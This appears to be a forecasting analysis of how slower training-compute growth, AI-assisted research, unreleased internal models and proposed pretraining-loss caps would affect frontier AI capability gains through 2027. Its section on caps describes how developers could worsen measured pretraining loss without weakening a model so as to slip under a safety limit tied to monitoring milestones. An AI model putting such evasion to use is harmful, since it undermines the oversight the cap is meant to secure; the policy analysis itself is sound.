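If growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the best models should gain roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year, compared with 14 on the trend for reasoning models up to September 2026. The low end applies if better methods also arrive more slowly, and the high end if AI systems speed up the search for them. Anthropic's unreleased models make the low end unlikely for the next jump, though it could still apply to later ones.

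### From compute growth to time horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues give the most explicit account of how a compute slowdown would affect capability. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F can be any smooth function. Let r stand for a yearly growth rate, measured as the change in a quantity's logarithm. The horizon then grows at this rate:

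r(horizon) = s × (r(C) + r(A))

The slope s is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%. To predict how fast methods improve, they use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that r(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β.

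Suppose E grows steadily. If A^β grows more slowly than E^λ, the fraction rises and methods improve faster. If A^β grows faster, the fraction falls and methods improve more slowly. The growth rate of A therefore settles at the point where both grow equally fast, which is when β × r(A) = λ × r(E). In the long run, then:

r(A) = (λ/β) × r(E)

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers keep dividing their R&D compute between experiments and training runs in the same proportions. Both then grow as fast as total R&D compute:

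r(horizon) = s × (1 + λ/β) × r(R&D compute)

If s, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Their estimate of s is 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, so the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. Ten times as much R&D compute would eventually come with a horizon about 7.7 times as long.

### How well the theory fits

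If the theory is right, each family of models trained with the same methods should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, and every family's line should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

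A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. The single slope then explained 95% of the variation.

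This test supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it has no bearing on the claim that experimental compute determines how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other theories with a constant slope would also pass it.

Recent history fits the claim about methods poorly. OpenAI's R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. With a factor of 0.89, the horizon should have grown about 2.4-fold a year, but METR's trend since 2023 is 6.9-fold. Reasoning training probably explains much of the difference. Its discovery raised efficiency far more than would be expected from the growth in experiments, and a smooth equation does not account for such jumps.

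### The predicted delays

To forecast the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They compared the resulting horizons with those from a forecast in which the historical growth rate continues.

| Milestone | Delay caused by slower compute growth |
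|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

Later milestones have longer delays because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% also lengthens the delay, since a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon.

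The last row lets the slope s fall as compute grows, which fits the data slightly better than a constant slope, explaining 97% of the variation instead of 95%. A developer then needs more compute for each further doubling of the horizon, so slower compute growth causes a longer delay. The better fit comes from only two model families, which is weak evidence for five additional years of delay, but the result does show how sensitive long-range forecasts are to a slight bend in the curve.

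Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. In this version, labour counts for about two thirds of the research input and experiments for one third, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference because it grows much more slowly than compute. If R&D compute grows fivefold a year, labour accounts for only about an eighth of the growth in the horizon.

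The same formula shows how much AI assistance could change the result. If fivefold compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, research labour would have to grow about 8-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to make up for the entire loss. Hiring can't achieve that, but AI systems that do researchers' work might. The main theory excludes this possibility, so Whitfill and colleagues present the theory as accurate only while compute, not labour, is the limit on research.

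### Three cases for slower compute growth

The ECI is a better scale for the next jump than the time horizon, because METR can no longer measure the best models' horizons reliably. The calculation below starts from an ECI gain of 14 points a year, with training compute growing fivefold and methods improving threefold over the same period. Compute growth adds 0.70 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year and better methods add 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Each order of magnitude therefore adds 14 / 1.18 = 11.9 points.

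Compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold, or 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

| What happens to methods | Compute | Methods | Total | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 14 |
| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| Methods keep improving threefold a year | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 10.4 |
| AI doubles the logarithmic growth of methods | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 16.1 |

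If improvement in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the main theory of Whitfill and colleagues, yearly capability gains fall by 43%. If methods keep improving at the same rate, gains fall by about a quarter. If AI doubles the logarithmic growth rate of methods, so that they improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, progress is slightly faster than before the compute slowdown. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies an even larger speedup in methods.

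The time horizon has roughly doubled with each 5-point gain. It would therefore double in seven and a half months at 8 points a year, six months at 10.4, and a little under four months at 16.1.

The change in methods matters most. Slower compute growth by itself costs 3.6 points a year, whereas the difference between methods that slow down with compute and methods that AI accelerates is 8 points. The initial rate of algorithmic progress matters less, as long as AI does not change it:

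| Methods before the slowdown | Points per order of magnitude | Methods slow with compute | Methods keep their pace | AI doubles their growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year | 14.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| 3× a year | 11.9 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 16.1 |
| 6× a year | 9.5 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| 20× a year | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 21.0 |

The lowest rate comes from Patel and Han, who measured efficiency gains of 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better models between 2019 and 2025. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. Their training runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and covered only pretraining, so the figure is probably too low for frontier models.

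The sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, though their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. It also agrees best with the slope they measured, about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A threefold rate requires a slope of 11.9, slightly higher than any they measured. The yearly gains of 11.1 and 18.5 points under the sixfold rate are therefore at least as defensible as the 10.4 and 16.1 under the threefold rate.

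Ho and colleagues also estimated that methods alone would add 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. That is about 7 ECI points, with a range of roughly 2 to 12.

The assumption about past compute growth could also be wrong. The largest known training runs grew fivefold a year, but the runs behind most leading models from 2023 to 2025 grew at most 1.55-fold a year. If the compute behind the best models now grows 2.5-fold a year, that acceleration would add about 2 points to their yearly gains, at 9 points per order of magnitude. A slowdown in the largest runs would reduce the best models' gains only if those models had come to depend on the largest runs.

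The starting rate of 14 points a year may also be too low, because the top ECI score rose at a rate of 17 to 19 points a year between April and November 2026. Starting from 18 raises the results in the three cases to about 10, 13 and 21 points. But the 21-point result partly counts AI assistance twice if that assistance has already contributed to the faster rate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

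Forecasts that extended a long capability trend have been fairly accurate, though usually too low. Predictions of an early slowdown and extrapolations from a single large jump have been less accurate so far.

Ho and colleagues made their projection by extending a trend. In late 2025, they found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August, that trend implied a score of 153.7 in November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.

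A year later, the projection had proved too low. It implied a score of about 166 or 167 for November 2026, or 170 at the top of the interval, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Changes in scoring may account for 2 or 3 points of the difference.

Ho and colleagues projected that in October 2028 models would score about 4.4 units, or roughly 192 on the ECI, and have a time horizon of 17 weeks. Models need to gain only about 9 ECI points a year from Fable 5.2's score to reach 192, so the projection could come true even if progress slows by a third.

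The same method would also have slightly underestimated the following year's progress if it had been applied in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. In both cases, a straight line missed an acceleration that started at about the time of the forecast.

#### Forecasts of a slowdown

Before GPT-5 appeared, one forecaster saw a 33% chance that growth in the number of training chips would slow significantly right after it, because of the electricity required. GPT-4's chips had needed about 15 to 25 megawatts. A GPT-5 with ten times as many chips would need about 250, more than the largest data centre the forecaster knew of. The next tenfold increase would need up to 2.5 gigawatts, which might take four years to build. The number of chips would then grow only 1.8-fold a year, and effective compute fourfold instead of 22-fold.

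Compute did not grow as forecast. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on much less compute than the forecast assumed, which the forecaster had listed as a way the forecast could fail. It then used its largest run so far to train GPT-6 Astra. Capability growth didn't slow either, as the ECI rose by 18 points a year between the two models. The forecaster was right, however, that developers would rely more on better methods and on inference compute.

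In early 2026, another forecaster expected growth in the time horizon to slow. The horizon was then doubling every three and a half months, and the forecaster's best guess was that it would return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute. Growth in reinforcement learning compute did slow, but the expected slowdown in capability growth had not appeared by November 2026.

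The 80% horizon gave this forecast more support. By one reading of METR's data in early 2026, that horizon had returned to its earlier slope after o3 but stayed above the old trend line. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI can yet show whether growth will slow in 2027.

Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast also can't be tested yet, because OpenAI's compute growth was not due to slow until about 2028. But their baseline already looks too cautious. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's updated time horizon of 3.6 hours implied about 8 hours by April 2026, but METR estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

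#### Extrapolations from Claude Mythos Preview

Extrapolating from the trend would instead have underestimated Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it scored about 161 in April 2026, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier (both scores are rough readings from a chart). Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so the gain of about 8 points was roughly half a year of progress in two months.

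Anthropic's estimate of the new rate depended on where it placed the break in the trend. A break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave 28.8 points a year, and a break at Opus 4.6 gave 67.4. The higher figure was based almost entirely on one model.

A forecaster took a speedup of about three, the middle of this range, and calculated the effect of the time horizon doubling every month. Starting from an estimated 87 hours in April, it would reach about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of human work. The forecaster thought this unlikely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

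The table extends each rate from April to the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

| Assumed rate per year | Implied AECI score in November |
|---|---|
| 15.5 (the old trend) | 170 |
| 28.8 (break at Opus 4.5) | 178 |
| 67.4 (break at Opus 4.6) | 201 |
| Fable 5.2's actual score | 179.4 |

The old trend was clearly too slow and the highest rate far too fast. The close match with 28.8 is partly luck, because the starting score is approximate and Anthropic may have revised the scale since April. Comparing scores that Anthropic published together avoids this problem. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, so Fable 5.2's score implies growth of about 23 points a year.

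dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar result by redrawing METR's graph of AECI scores. The graph's recent trend is 29 points a year. A one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the data quite well. Applied to the old rate of 15.5, that slope is about 25 points a year. According to Mowshowitz, public models alone could even be consistent with a one-time jump and no lasting change in the rate, but Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

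If the acceleration happened because Anthropic adopted reasoning training late, as nostalgebraist suggests, it is a poor guide to how much AI assistance will add from now on. The scenario in which AI doubles the rate at which methods improve would then have much less support.

#### Benchmark scores and expert expectations

At least one trend forecast was too high. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted a general measure of capability. The team forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, but the top score was still 80.9% in February. Mythos Preview passed 87% in April, but by then the test was no longer reliable.

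Greenblatt and other experts also underestimated the speedup of AI research in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, although Anthropic had already estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in a document published about six weeks before METR's report.

### What unreleased models show

Developers already have models that are better than those the public can use, so part of the next jump has already happened. On 4 December, Kaplan published the scores and pretraining losses of three internal Anthropic models. 机器之心 lists them alongside the released ones:

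| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal model from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. That is about three months of progress at the AECI trend of 29 points a year, or almost a year of progress if methods slow in proportion to compute.

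Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the public ECI. As a rough conversion, if a point is about the same size on both scales, the November model would score about 181 on the public ECI, 12 points above GPT-6 Astra. The three cases predict scores of 177, 179 and 185 a year after Astra's release. If Anthropic releases the November model or something equally capable before September 2027, the next jump would exceed the two lower predictions, even without further progress.

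The scores may somewhat overstate the relative performance of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. This affects the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, but should matter less for the difference between two Anthropic models. A larger risk is that the November model did unusually well on benchmarks with automatically checkable answers and will be a smaller improvement on other work.

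Internal models are not always a generation ahead. The August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. It may have been an early version of the same pretrained model, before Anthropic applied more post-training. dprkay suspects the same of two internal models in METR's graph that share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points.

The time between internal use and release can be short. METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 includes observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. METR already considered the model a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though probably not able to fully automate AI research. If the interval is similar for the internal model from November, it would reach the public around January 2027.

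OpenAI has published less about its unreleased model from November and hasn't given a capability score for it. The model's pretraining loss on OpenAI's code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, that difference is about ten weeks of progress.

The next jump will also be harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is struggling to make its evaluations keep up with the abilities most relevant to AI research.

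### Pauses and caps

A pause in pretraining mainly changes when a jump happens. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks equals about 1.6 points of progress at 14 points a year, or 3.3 at the faster AECI trend. These figures overstate the effect because researchers can keep improving methods and post-training existing models during the delay. The delay does not affect the November model, whose pretraining was already complete.

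OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed shared limits on pretraining loss. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. How much this would slow capability growth depends on how much post-training can improve a model whose pretraining no longer improves.

Past gains at a constant loss have varied widely. Anthropic's models rose from 130 to 140.5 on the AECI between June 2024 and February 2025, a rate of about 16 points a year, while their loss stayed at 0.279. Being unable to lower the loss would not have slowed that progress. But expanding reinforcement learning took few resources then, and that is no longer true. Ivanov's estimate that about half of open-weight models' yearly progress came without a lower loss is a more cautious guide.

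Suppose developers would gain 10.4 points a year without a cap, and a cap halves that gain. After six months, the best models would be 2.6 points behind where they would otherwise have been. If post-training also stopped helping without better pretraining, the gap would be 5.2 points.

Much of this loss could disappear once the cap is lifted. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. A company could then apply all of them at once and return to something close to the original trend. The first release after the cap would look like an unusually large jump, although capability would be no higher than without the cap.

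The stock of unused methods could grow quickly. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs. They still support a cap on loss alone, because it would buy time and developers might never lift it entirely. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could make further progress despite the cap.

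Kaplan expects a cap on loss to push developers toward smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Developers could also make the measured loss worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding a second training objective. Kaplan takes this seriously because, in 机器之心's summary, customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company loses almost nothing if the number is worse. A lower score on a capability index is harder to fake without making the product worse.

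Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a new model can take part in AI research, to allow time for safety evaluations. The wait would not change the new model's own capability, but it would delay that model's contribution to its successor. The effect would be largest if improvements in methods depend on AI assistance while compute growth slows.
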